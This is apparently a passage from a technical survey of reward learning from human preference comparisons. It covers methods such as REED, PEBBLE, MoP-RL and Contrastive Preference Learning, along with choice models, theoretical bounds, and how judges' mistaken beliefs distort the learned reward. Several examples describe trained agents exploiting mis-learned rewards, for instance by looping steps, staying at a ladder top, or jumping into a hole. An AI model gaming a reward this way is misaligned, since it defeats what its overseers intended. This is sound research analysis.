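Metcalf and colleagues say that REED does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. This is roughly right for the three walking and running tasks. With 50 labels, the better REED variant beat PEBBLE with 500 on Quadruped and came fairly close on Walker and Cheetah. The Quadruped result is the least certain, because the paper's text gives a range of 65 to 85 per cent for REED with 50 labels, while its table lists one variant at 31 per cent.

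The two tasks in which a robot arm handles objects showed no such saving. The distillation variant failed because it learned to represent all states identically, which makes the next state trivial to predict. Even with 10,000 labels, which would take a person about 13 hours, every method scored less than half of what the true reward achieved on Sweep Into. SURF did better than PEBBLE on average, at 0.55 against 0.46, but worse on Cheetah with 500 labels. These results are much less impressive than the one for opening a window, so the saving depends heavily on the task.

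To check that the gain came from learning the dynamics, the researchers replaced next-state prediction with another task that needs no labels, recognising altered versions of the same image. With 50 labels on Walker, the score barely changed, from 0.055 to 0.056. On Button Press, the new network layout without next-state prediction scored 0.58 with 2,500 labels, higher than REED. Prediction therefore seems to help with walking and running, while the layout may explain the gain on Button Press.

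### Questions about imagined behaviour

MoP-RL uses its dynamics model to create the clips. To choose an action, the program samples many sequences of actions and predicts where each would lead. It keeps those with the highest predicted reward, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats. Behaviour is mostly poor in early rounds and improves in later ones, so trajectories from different rounds make varied pairs. From these, the program picks the pairs whose answers should provide the most information about the reward. The robot doesn't have to perform any of this behaviour, so a person can judge a dangerous fall without the robot having to fall.

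Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL and PEBBLE on a simulated task in which a robot scratches a person's itch, giving each method 80 labels. MoP-RL scored −26.9 after 8 attempts at the task, while PEBBLE scored −46.1 after 100. But MoP-RL had already used 2,500 attempts to learn the dynamics, while PEBBLE had used 150 to explore. A program supplied all the labels, making no mistakes and skipping close pairs. *UBP2* (2026) describes a method that learns the dynamics and the reward together from scratch.

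The dynamics in REED and MoP-RL are the learner's estimate of how the environment works. Neither method represents what the person thinks would happen. MoP-RL adds another possible source of error, because people judge the dynamics model's predictions instead of real events. Suppose the model was trained only on a dry ledge. Its predictions will show the agent crossing safely even after the ledge has frozen, and a person who doesn't know about the ice will have no reason to object.

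### What theory promises

A comparison contains less information than a reward, so one might expect an agent to need much more practice to learn from comparisons. Wang and colleagues prove that it need not. They put a program between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The program keeps track of every reward function that still fits the answers so far and, each time the algorithm needs the reward for a trajectory, does the following:

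1. It checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better the trajectory is than a fixed reference trajectory. If so, it returns that difference as the reward and asks nothing.
2. If they disagree, it asks the person to compare the trajectory with the reference many times over.
3. It converts the proportion of wins into a reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, for example, winning 88 per cent of the time means being better by 2.
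4. It discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

With this program, the agent needs no more environment steps than the same algorithm would need with true rewards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons is at most

d² / (α² g²)

Here d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, it is roughly the number of features. The tolerance g is the largest error in the rewards at which the learning algorithm still works, and α is the smallest slope of the choice model, the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability. The length of training isn't in the formula, so an agent that trains for longer doesn't have to ask more questions.

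The proof requires the true reward to be among the candidates and the algorithm to tolerate small errors in the rewards. It also requires the choice model to be known and its slope never to fall below α. Wang and colleagues show that these last two conditions cannot simply be dropped, because even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the best policy if the choice model is unknown or if the judge never makes a mistake. The earlier example of a gamble that might win 9 or 11 illustrates the second case.

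The bound is much less informative about the human time needed than about the practice needed. If people compare single steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the Bradley-Terry slope α is at least 0.197, and dividing by α² multiplies the number of comparisons by 26. If they compare whole attempts whose returns can differ by 10, α can be as low as 0.000045, and the factor is about 485 million. The bound is an upper limit, so a practical method may need far fewer comparisons. The proof also treats repeated answers as independent, whereas someone who has misunderstood a clip will probably give the same wrong answer every time.

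Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study an agent that starts with a fixed set of comparisons, possibly from a poor judge, and then explores on its own. They give the first guarantees of their kind on how far the final policy falls short of the best one, averaged over the possible rewards and dynamics.

### Recent results with real people's labels

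Several recent methods learn *offline*, from recorded behaviour and a fixed set of labels, so the agent takes no steps in the environment during training. Someone still had to collect the recordings. *PrefMoE* compares four such methods using labels from real people, 100 annotators for the walking and maze tasks and 10 for the manipulation tasks. The first two rows show scores on a scale where 100 is expert level, and the last row shows success rates.

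| Tasks | Plain reward model | RIME-offline | PrefMMT (2025) | PrefMoE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| six walking and running tasks | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| two mazes | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| five manipulation tasks | 62.7% | 62.5% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

The plain model and RIME-offline both score each step separately, but RIME-offline is also designed to filter out wrong labels. In PrefMMT, the reward for a step can depend on earlier steps in the clip. PrefMoE adds four sub-networks that can each learn a different standard of judgement, and it mixes them in proportions that depend on the clip. All four methods had the same labels, so the gains come from using them better. Most of the improvement came with PrefMMT, and the further gain from PrefMoE on the manipulation tasks is smaller than the variation between runs.

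Another way to get more from a comparison is to ask for a reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses these reasons to learn which features of a clip mattered. In simulated robot-arm experiments, a reward learned from 6,000 comparisons with reasons on three tasks transferred better to a new task, with no new labels, than the rewards from two other methods. A program generated the comparisons and reasons from the true reward, so the experiment does not show how much longer people would take to give reasons.

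### How much wrong answers cost

Most of the evidence on saving labels comes from simulated judges that never make a mistake. B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark by the researchers behind PEBBLE and a colleague, was a response to this. In it, Lee and colleagues give a perfect judge one flaw at a time. Besides the mistaken, skipping and tying judges described earlier, there are two others:

- The *random* judge chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If one clip is better by 1, it picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time.
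- The *short-sighted* judge pays more attention to the end of a clip. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the next, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about two thirds of the weight.

B-Pref presents its results as charts, but Metcalf and colleagues repeated the tests and give figures. These are the scores for PEBBLE, on the same scale as before:

| Judge | Quadruped, 2,000 labels | Walker, 1,000 labels | Button Press, 20,000 labels |
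|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| random | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| mistaken | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| short-sighted | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| skipping | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| tying | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

On Quadruped, PEBBLE scored 0.56 with only 500 perfect labels, so getting one answer in ten wrong lowered the score about as much as losing three quarters of the labels. On Walker, the same error rate lowered it about as much as losing half of them. Hurrying people through more comparisons to save time could therefore easily introduce errors that hurt performance more than the extra labels help.

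Better reward models reduce the damage from a judge's mistakes but don't eliminate it. With 2,000 labels on Quadruped, the contrastive version of REED scored 1.3 with the perfect judge and 0.70 with the one that made mistakes. Lee and colleagues also softened the labels to allow for mistakes, much as the 2017 method does, but this helped only marginally.

*PrefMoE* took labels from real people and reversed a further 30 per cent of them. On the walking and running tasks, PrefMoE then kept 88 per cent of its original score, while PrefMMT kept 74 per cent. RIME-offline kept about 89 per cent, but its original score was much lower.

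These artificial errors are all equally likely on every pair they affect, except the random judge's, whose likelihood depends on how close the clips are. Real errors may depend on what a clip shows in more complicated ways. One hint of this is that RIME-offline's filter lowered the success rate on three of the five manipulation tasks. The researchers suggest that it was discarding honest answers to ambiguous clips, such as those of the robot moving between stages of a task, but they did not test this. If they are right, a filter built to remove random mistakes can also remove some of the most informative labels.

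### What a simulated judge cannot get wrong

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a direct comparison between simulated and human judges. The researchers trained the same offline method on labels from each, with five runs per data set:

| Data set | Simulated judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
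| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Door Open | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Drawer Open | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Plate Slide | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep Into | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The averages are close, which suggests that simulated judges are a reasonable guide to performance on familiar benchmarks. The exception is Walker2d, where human labels lowered the score by 17 points on one data set. The last two tasks have identical simulated scores and spreads between runs, so one row may be a copying error. The labels for the four manipulation tasks came from only four people.

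This similarity is little reassurance about mistaken beliefs. Every judge in B-Pref starts from the true rewards of the steps in the clip and does not use the dynamics. Suppose one clip in the grid world shows the agent stepping from the start onto the ledge and another shows it going up to the top left square. Each step has a reward of −1, so a perfect simulated judge calls a tie whether the ledge is dry or icy. A person who thinks about what happens next may prefer the ledge if they believe it is dry and the top row if they believe it is icy. If they are wrong about the ice, their answer will be wrong too, and none of the six judges can imitate that error.

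Labels from real people can contain errors of this kind, but a benchmark score cannot identify them. The drop on Walker2d could be due to slips, to people wanting something other than a high score, or to their misjudging where the robot's movements would lead. An experiment would have to measure or control what the judges believe about the dynamics to tell these causes apart.

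## What the methods assume about the person who judges

Every method for learning from comparisons has a choice model, which is a guess about how people judge. People's mistaken beliefs about the environment can distort the learned reward only if those beliefs affect their answers. This can happen when people judge where the agent is heading, because they rely on their beliefs about what comes next, but not when they just add up what happens on the screen.

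### Three ways to score a clip

Nearly all choice models in this literature keep the Bradley-Terry formula but differ in the score they give each clip:

partial return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

cumulative advantage = Σ A(sₜ, aₜ) = Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)]

bootstrapped return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V̂(s_T)

The sums run over the steps of the clip, and s_T is the clip's final state. The 2017 method and most of its successors use *partial return*. *Cumulative advantage* is the negative of *regret*, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposed regret in 2022. Marklund and Van Roy's *bootstrapped return* adds V̂, the person's own estimate of the reward to come after the clip ends. This estimate may be wrong.

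Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a grid in which a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. In a simplified version, the grid is a row of seven squares with the treasure in square 7 and the robot in square 2. An ordinary move earns −1, reaching the treasure earns 10, and later rewards count in full. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left to square 1, and clip B shows it taking two steps right to square 4.

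Some people think the left edge is a wall. For them, square 1 is six moves from the treasure and has a value of 5, while square 4 has a value of 8. Others think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. For them, square 1 is one move from the treasure and has a value of 10, while square 4 still has a value of 8. The two clips then score as follows:

| | A (wall) | B (wall) | Chance of choosing A (wall) | A (wraps) | B (wraps) | Chance of choosing A (wraps) |
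|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| partial return | −1 | −2 | 0.73 | −1 | −2 | 0.73 |
| cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | −3 | 0.95 |
| bootstrapped return | 4 | 6 | 0.12 | 9 | 6 | 0.95 |

Partial return favours A whatever the person believes, because A is shorter. The other two scores favour the clip that the person thinks brings the robot closer to the treasure. Those two scores give the same probabilities as each other here. Because no move depends on chance, the cumulative advantage is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting square, which is the same for both clips.

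Partial return and bootstrapped return can disagree with cumulative advantage when chance affects the outcome. In the icy ledge example from the first section, an agent that crosses safely by luck has a return of 8, compared with 4.58 for the detour. Partial return and bootstrapped return both favour the crossing. But the crossing's cumulative advantage is about −29.6, because stepping onto the ice was a bad decision regardless of the outcome. The 2022 paper suggests that people may be able to judge either the decision or the outcome, and that their training and the interface probably influence which they judge.

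### Where the dynamics enter

The formula for partial return contains only the rewards within a clip. If people score only what they see, their beliefs about the environment, even false ones, do not affect the learned reward. The method does assume that people ignore the future, which is roughly what the 2017 instructions told contractors to do. If people look ahead anyway, the learner attributes the rewards they expected later to the steps in the clip. For example, someone who thinks the treasure grid wraps around will prefer clip A, and the learner will assign reward to stepping left itself.

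Cumulative advantage depends on the dynamics through Q and V. To infer rewards from advantages, the learner has to use some dynamics in the formulas for Q and V. It uses the environment's own, and so makes the matched-dynamics assumption. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* acknowledges that its model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely where they have little expertise.

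In return, the regret model can learn things that the partial-return model cannot. The paper proves that unlimited comparisons made by regret always determine which policies are best. In the earlier gamble, an error-free judge who goes by partial return gives the same answers whether the win is worth 9 or 11. If the win is worth 11, a judge who goes by regret prefers the gamble to the safe option even when the gamble loses. If the win is worth 9, this judge prefers the safe option, so one comparison is enough to tell the two values apart.

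The method assumes that the judge knows the odds. Suppose a gamble gives an even chance of winning something worth 11 or losing 10, but the judge thinks the chance of winning is 40 per cent. The judge then expects to lose 1.6 on average and prefers the safe option. A learner that uses the true odds will wrongly infer that the win is worth less than 10.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from demonstrations, has a built-in assumption that the demonstrator chooses well under the true dynamics. It has no equivalent of partial return, because an action reveals a goal only through what the person expected the action to achieve. The clips in a comparison also show what happened, so the person's choice can reveal whether they liked the result. For this reason, Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may take weaker assumptions with comparisons than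 with demonstrations.

If a demonstrator who believes the squares wrap around steers the robot left from square 2 and keeps pushing at the edge, inverse reinforcement learning will infer that the demonstrator likes square 1. Behavioural cloning and GAIL infer no reward, so their formulas include no assumption about the demonstrator's beliefs, but the policies they train will also push at the edge. Shaheen and colleagues' claim that the main methods all assume matched dynamics therefore fits demonstrations well, but whether it fits comparisons depends on whether people look ahead.

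### Evidence that people look ahead

Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 study as evidence that people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it, because the study's learned rewards were high for behaviour that usually comes before a success. This is weak evidence about people, because the labels came from a simulated judge that only added up the rewards within each clip. The earlier behaviour probably got high rewards because the reward model has to divide a clip's total among its steps. The contractors in the 2018 Atari experiments are a better example, since they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, despite instructions to judge only the visible outcome.

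*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* contains the most direct test. The paper motivates it with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, so the first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

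In the experiment, workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk judged clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50, and either one ended the attempt. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that cost 1. The workers saw these rewards and penalties as amounts of money. They learned the rewards and the dynamics by driving the van on practice maps, drove it twice on the real map, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed anyone who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

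They then measured how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to, using the cross-entropy loss:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| coin toss | 0.69 |
| partial return | 0.62 |
| regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's answers better than the partial return model, but neither predicted them well. Their losses correspond to giving the actual answers an average probability of roughly 57 per cent under regret and 54 per cent under partial return.

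When a second analysis held the difference in partial return between the two clips fixed, people's choices still correlated at 0.3 or more with how much each clip improved the van's position. This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a clip. It doesn't show whether they judge by regret or by bootstrapped return. Those two models differ on whether the starting square matters, and the analysis used a single measure of improvement, the value of the final square minus the value of the starting one, which doesn't isolate the starting square's effect.

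The regret model also needed fewer answers. The researchers split the data into sets of different sizes and learned a reward from each. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 answers, regret led to nearly optimal driving more often than partial return. If anything, the comparison favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help it. Without those pairs, partial return did worse than driving at random.

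The researchers taught participants how the grid worked, removed those who had not understood, and calculated regret from the true dynamics. The experiment therefore supports the view that people look ahead, but it cannot show what happens when they look ahead with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics.

Some researchers avoid the question by having judges compare whole attempts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this with simulated judges, and cites the 2022 findings as its reason for not scoring short clips by partial return. If two attempts begin and end in the same state and nothing depends on chance, the models rank the attempts the same way. However, comparing whole attempts makes it harder to learn which steps made an attempt good.

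### When an advantage passes for a reward

If people judge by regret, most existing methods fit the wrong model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses what these methods learn. Training fits a number to each step so that the sums over clips explain people's answers. These numbers are rewards if the answers follow partial return, but if the answers follow regret, they are advantages, which the software then treats as rewards.

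Using the advantage as the reward does no harm when the advantage is exact. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage, so the highest possible return is zero, and an agent can get it only by choosing a best action every time. The advantage is the shaped reward from the section on demonstrations, with V as the shaping function. It is also easy to learn from, because the agent finds out at once whether an action was a mistake. In simulations on 100 small grids, agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward, even when the advantage was an estimate.

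An estimated advantage can safely be used as a reward if its highest value in every state is exactly zero. Comparisons do not guarantee this, because they leave a constant undetermined. In the treasure grid with a wall, moving right has an advantage of 0, and moving left has an advantage of −2 from any square that is to the right of the wall. If the estimates are all 0.5 too high, a step right and a step back add up to −1, and the robot still heads for the treasure. If they are all 1.5 too high, the same two steps add up to +1, and the robot gets the most reward by repeating them forever.

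Knox and colleagues tested whether such loops predict the damage. They ran 1,080 simulations on 90 small grids, with a simulated judge that judged by regret. Each simulation compared an agent that treated the learned numbers as rewards with an agent that took the action with the highest number in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the highest total around any loop correctly predicted which agent did better. A positive total discourages an agent from finishing and a negative one encourages it to finish, whether or not it should.

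One remedy is to let the clips continue after an attempt has ended, with zero reward for every further step. This brought the highest values closer to zero, but not to zero. If people do judge by regret, it is simpler to take the action with the highest learned advantage, which needs no further reinforcement learning and is unaffected by the constant. Knox and colleagues think their results explain why partial return works so well in practice despite describing people poorly. But they warn against relying on it, because a bias towards or against finishing often remains.

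They reinterpret chatbot training in the same way. Developers usually train a chatbot to produce the response with the highest learned score, as if the conversation ended there. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since later turns matter too. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for the rest of the conversation, and picking the highest-scoring response is correct. But on this reading the annotators must predict how users will react to each response, so the matched-dynamics assumption would apply to chatbots as well.

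The reassuring result depends on people judging by regret. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines people who judge by bootstrapped return. In its setting, people compare two single steps from the same state, and there are enough such pairs to link all the states. Given unlimited answers, a learner that assumes partial return assigns each state a reward equal to its value plus a constant.

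Rewarding value is much more dangerous than rewarding advantage, because the agent can collect value at every step just by staying in a high-value state. Marklund and colleagues prove how bad this can get in an environment with three states. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, reaches a goal with reward M, and returns to the common state. Suppose M is 20 and the average wait is 100 steps. Going round the cycle earns 19 every 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 1 instead of −1. Under this learned reward, the cycle earns 0.21 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 1, so the agent stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

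In this example the person's beliefs are correct. The failure occurs because the learner treats a step towards the goal as the goal itself. The theorem covers only this small environment, though the researchers expect the same problem wherever the agent can rarely revisit valuable states but can stay in states that lead to them. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), gives an example from Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on people's comparisons got stuck at the top of the ladder.

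### Learning a policy without a reward model

If comparisons reveal advantages, a learner can go straight from them to a policy. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this by using the maximum-entropy formula in reverse. If a policy chooses actions with probability exp(A(s, a) / α), then

A(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

Here α sets how much the policy values randomness. Putting this into the cumulative advantage gives each clip the score

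S = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The score uses only the policy's probabilities, with no reward or value. Training adjusts the policy with a cross-entropy loss so that these scores predict people's answers. Suppose α and γ are 1, and the current policy would take the two actions in the preferred clip with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and those in the rejected clip with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities within each clip gives 0.4 and 0.1, so the predicted chance of the person's answer is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Training increases this chance by making the preferred actions more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

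The arbitrary constant also disappears, because raising the score of every action in a state would make the policy's probabilities add up to more than 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret. With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions that don't appear in the data, so in practice the method needs an extra term to discourage those policies.

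On simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images as input, it matched earlier methods that use reinforcement learning, while running 1.6 times faster with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) still starts from a version of it that measures the policy against a reference policy, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) adopts it because it avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

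However, the method finds the policy that is best under the dynamics the person believes in. If those beliefs are wrong, the agent can't plan again under the true dynamics, because the method doesn't learn a separate reward function. For example, if the person answering thinks the treasure grid wraps around, the learned policy will send the robot left.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also do without a reward model but ask less of the judge. They object that people may not know the best policy, in which case they cannot estimate how far a clip falls short of it. Their judge only has to predict how the agent on the screen will carry on. A clip of L steps gets the score

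S = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴸ⁻² r_(L−1) + γᴸ⁻¹ Q̂(s_L, a_L)

Q̂ is the judge's estimate of the return from the last action onwards if the agent keeps behaving as it does now. The estimate can be too high or too low by up to ν. Watching the clips may help people make this estimate, since they see how the agent tends to behave. Their beliefs about what the agent can do could also affect the estimate. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines beliefs of this kind.

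The method asks many judges about each pair and converts the proportion of wins into a difference in score. It then makes the actions in better clips more likely. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

√(L log(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γᴸ⁻¹ ν

N is the number of steps the judges watch. Longer clips make the second term smaller, because less of the score depends on what the judges predict. They also make the first term larger, because the same viewing time covers fewer clips. With γ = 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 reduces the weight on the judge's error from 0.96 to 0.61 and multiplies the first term by about 3.2.

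The formula thus tolerates wrong beliefs only up to a limit. In the treasure grid, someone who believes in the wrap and expects the robot to take the shortest way overvalues square 1 by 5, half the treasure's value, and the bound guarantees little when errors are that large.

In SP3O's experiments, the simulated judge used the rewards that actually followed each clip as its estimate, so the experiments did not test mistaken predictions. On three simulated robots, SP3O with a suitable clip length did better than three other methods without reward models when attempts were long. But with attempts of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, one training run needed 4.5 million simulated answers (100 updates, 900 pairs per update and 50 answers per pair). The researchers say the method suits only situations where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest that an AI system could provide it.

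### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy aim to recover the person's goal even when the beliefs behind the answers are wrong. Their learner fits two functions to the comparisons at once, a reward r and an estimate V̂ of the reward still to come. It then keeps r and discards V̂. They prove that this works if two axioms hold:

1. *Reward representation.* Some reward function expresses the person's preferences between possible futures, including uncertain ones.
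2. *Alignment.* The person has some picture of how the future unfolds, consisting of dynamics and a policy. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the futures that would follow it under that picture.

The picture in the second axiom doesn't have to be true. The theorem guarantees that, under the axioms, there is a pair of functions r and V̂ whose bootstrapped returns reproduce all the person's preferences between clips. It also guarantees that r expresses the person's real goal in any such pair.

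This is possible because some clips end in the same state. Suppose the robot moves from square 1 to square 2 in one clip and from square 3 to square 2 in another. V̂ of the final state is the same for both and cancels, so someone who judges by bootstrapped return will rate the clips equally, whether or not they believe in the wrap. The learner can infer that the two moves have the same reward, so it has to attribute the person's preference for the left edge to a high V̂ for square 1 instead of a high reward.

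The theorem applies only to a person who believes that the way a clip ends can affect what happens for a while, but not how often the agent visits each state in the long run. Someone who thinks the agent can do permanent damage may not believe this.

Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens when the learner's choice model differs from the way people judge. The table shows when unlimited comparisons are sure to lead to the right reward, assuming that a learner who needs the dynamics knows the true ones:

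| How the person judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| partial return | yes | no | yes |
| cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| cumulative advantage, mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
| bootstrapped return, correct or mistaken beliefs | no | no | yes |

The learner that assumes bootstrapped return does at least as well as the other learners in every row. It can handle people who judge by partial return because it can set V̂ to zero everywhere.

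The entries for mismatched models come from small counterexamples. In one, an agent in a good state loses a little reward by staying there and nothing by moving to a bad state, where it then loses 1 at every step. A person who judges single steps by partial return prefers the move, and a learner that assumes cumulative advantage infers that moving is the better decision. In another, an action with reward 0 leads to a state that the person values at 1, and an action with reward 0.5 leads to a state they value at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so a person who judges by them prefers the first action. If this pair appears often enough in the data, a learner that assumes partial return will infer that the first action has the higher reward, even if the person's state values are correct.

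The row for people who judge by cumulative advantage with mistaken beliefs is the most worrying, because no learner in the table can handle them. In the treasure grid, someone who believes in the wrap thinks that moving left from square 1 reaches the treasure, so they judge the move to have an advantage of 0. All three learners will accept that value. A robot trained on the result earns 0 for walking to the left edge and pushing at the wall forever, but −3 for walking from square 2 to the treasure.

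It then matters whether people judge by bootstrapped return or by regret, and the two clips that end in square 2 could help to find out. Bootstrapped return predicts a tie, while regret predicts that people who see a wall will prefer the move from square 1, towards the treasure, with probability 0.88. Many people probably would prefer it, which counts against bootstrapped return as a description of how they judge. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the state in which a clip starts, so that the model also covers people who judge by a form of regret based on the outcomes they see.

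The learning procedure was tested on two simulated people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid and stay there. Both think that each move succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. One knows that the robot cannot pass through walls, while the other thinks the grid wraps around and so places a high value on every corner. Each compared pairs of short random walks and chose according to their bootstrapped returns, meaning the reward collected along a walk plus the value that person places on its final position.

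The learner recovered the same reward from both. For a grid of 25 squares, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the goal is worth 1 and every other square 0. Predicting 0 for every square would give an error of 0.2. At the 2018 annotators' rate of 750 comparisons an hour, 15,000 would take 20 hours. Learning was slower when the simulated person cared more about the future relative to the present, and faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same square, so that V̂ cancelled. The researchers had excluded such pairs from the 15,000 to make the problem harder.

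The choosers were programs that followed exactly the formula the learner was fitting, so the simulation tests the algorithm but not its assumptions about how people choose. The choosers' beliefs also never changed. A real person who watched the robot walk into a wall might stop believing in the wrap halfway through the labelling, and Marklund and Van Roy leave such changes in belief to future work.

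## What a wrong picture of the environment does to the learned reward

If people look ahead when they judge, a learner has to assume something about what they expect to happen. Suppose someone compares two plans for crossing a grid before the agent tries either. The short plan takes four steps, and the first two end on tiles beside a hole. The long plan takes eight steps and stays away from the hole. Each step scores −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and later rewards are not discounted. A step that ends in a fall scores −100 instead of −1 and ends the attempt.

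The ground is firm, so the short plan is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the long one 10 − 8 = 2. But the person thinks the ground is icy and that each edge tile carries a 1 in 3 chance of a fall. For them, the short plan is worth

⅓ × (−100) + 2/9 × (−101) + 4/9 × 6 = −53.1

The three terms represent a fall on the first tile, a fall on the second, and a safe crossing. The person chooses the long plan.

A learner that assumes firm ground can't attribute this choice to fear of falling, because nobody falls in its model. Suppose it is given the rewards for taking a step and reaching the goal, and has to estimate only a penalty for standing on an edge tile. The short plan is then worth 6 minus twice the penalty, which is less than 2 only if the penalty is above 2. To explain the choice, the learner must infer a dislike of edges that the person doesn't have.

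Suppose the learned penalty is 4 for each tile at the edge of a hole. Elsewhere, the only route to a goal takes four steps, two of them on such tiles, and the agent can also stay where it is for a reward of 0. The trip is worth 6, but the learned reward values it at 6 − 8 = −2, so the agent stays put. A fence around the hole would reassure the person but not change the agent's behaviour, because the penalty applies to the tile and not to the risk of falling.

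The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the ground really is icy and the learner knows it, but the person thinks it is firm and chooses the short plan. If the learner now has to infer the reward h for a fall, it needs

⅓h + 2/9 (h − 1) + 4/9 × 6 > 2

which gives h > −0.8. The learner concludes that falling into the hole is less bad than taking a step. An agent trained on this reward will cross the ice, for a true expected return of −53. If h is −0.5 and the goal is 11 steps away, it will prefer to jump into a hole right beside it.

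### Why more answers do not help

With unlimited answers, a learner that uses the Bradley-Terry formula will choose the penalty that reproduces the person's own gap between the two plans. On firm ground, the result depends on the risk the person believes in:

| Believed chance of a fall, per edge tile | Value the person gives the short plan | Penalty the learner infers, per edge tile |
|---|---|---|
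| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 10% | −14.2 | 10.1 |
| 33.3% | −53.1 | 29.6 |

The correct penalty is zero. More answers reduce the random error in the last column's figures but don't bring them closer to zero. In the bottom row, the formula predicts that the person will pick the short plan about once in 10²⁴ comparisons, so every answer in a real data set will be the same. A higher penalty will then always fit slightly better, and the penalty will keep growing until something else in the training stops it.

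A wider variety of plans might reveal that something is wrong. For someone who believes in the 1 in 3 risk, a four-step plan loses 35 points of value if it has one edge tile, 59 if it has two and 75 if it has three. No fixed penalty per tile fits all three figures, and a researcher might notice the poor fit. But a neural network can give each tile its own penalty and fit the answers well without representing the ice.

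### Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's false beliefs and other errors, and an observer sees only the resulting policy.

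They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial: take a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. So even an observer who can predict the person perfectly can't rule out any reward function. Someone who always takes the long way round might

- want to reach the goal and believe the edge is icy;
- believe the edge is firm and dislike edges;
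- want nothing at all and walk that way out of habit;
- hate every step of the long way and always do what they hate most.

An agent that has to act on such evidence can do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that, whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that the evidence does not rule out.

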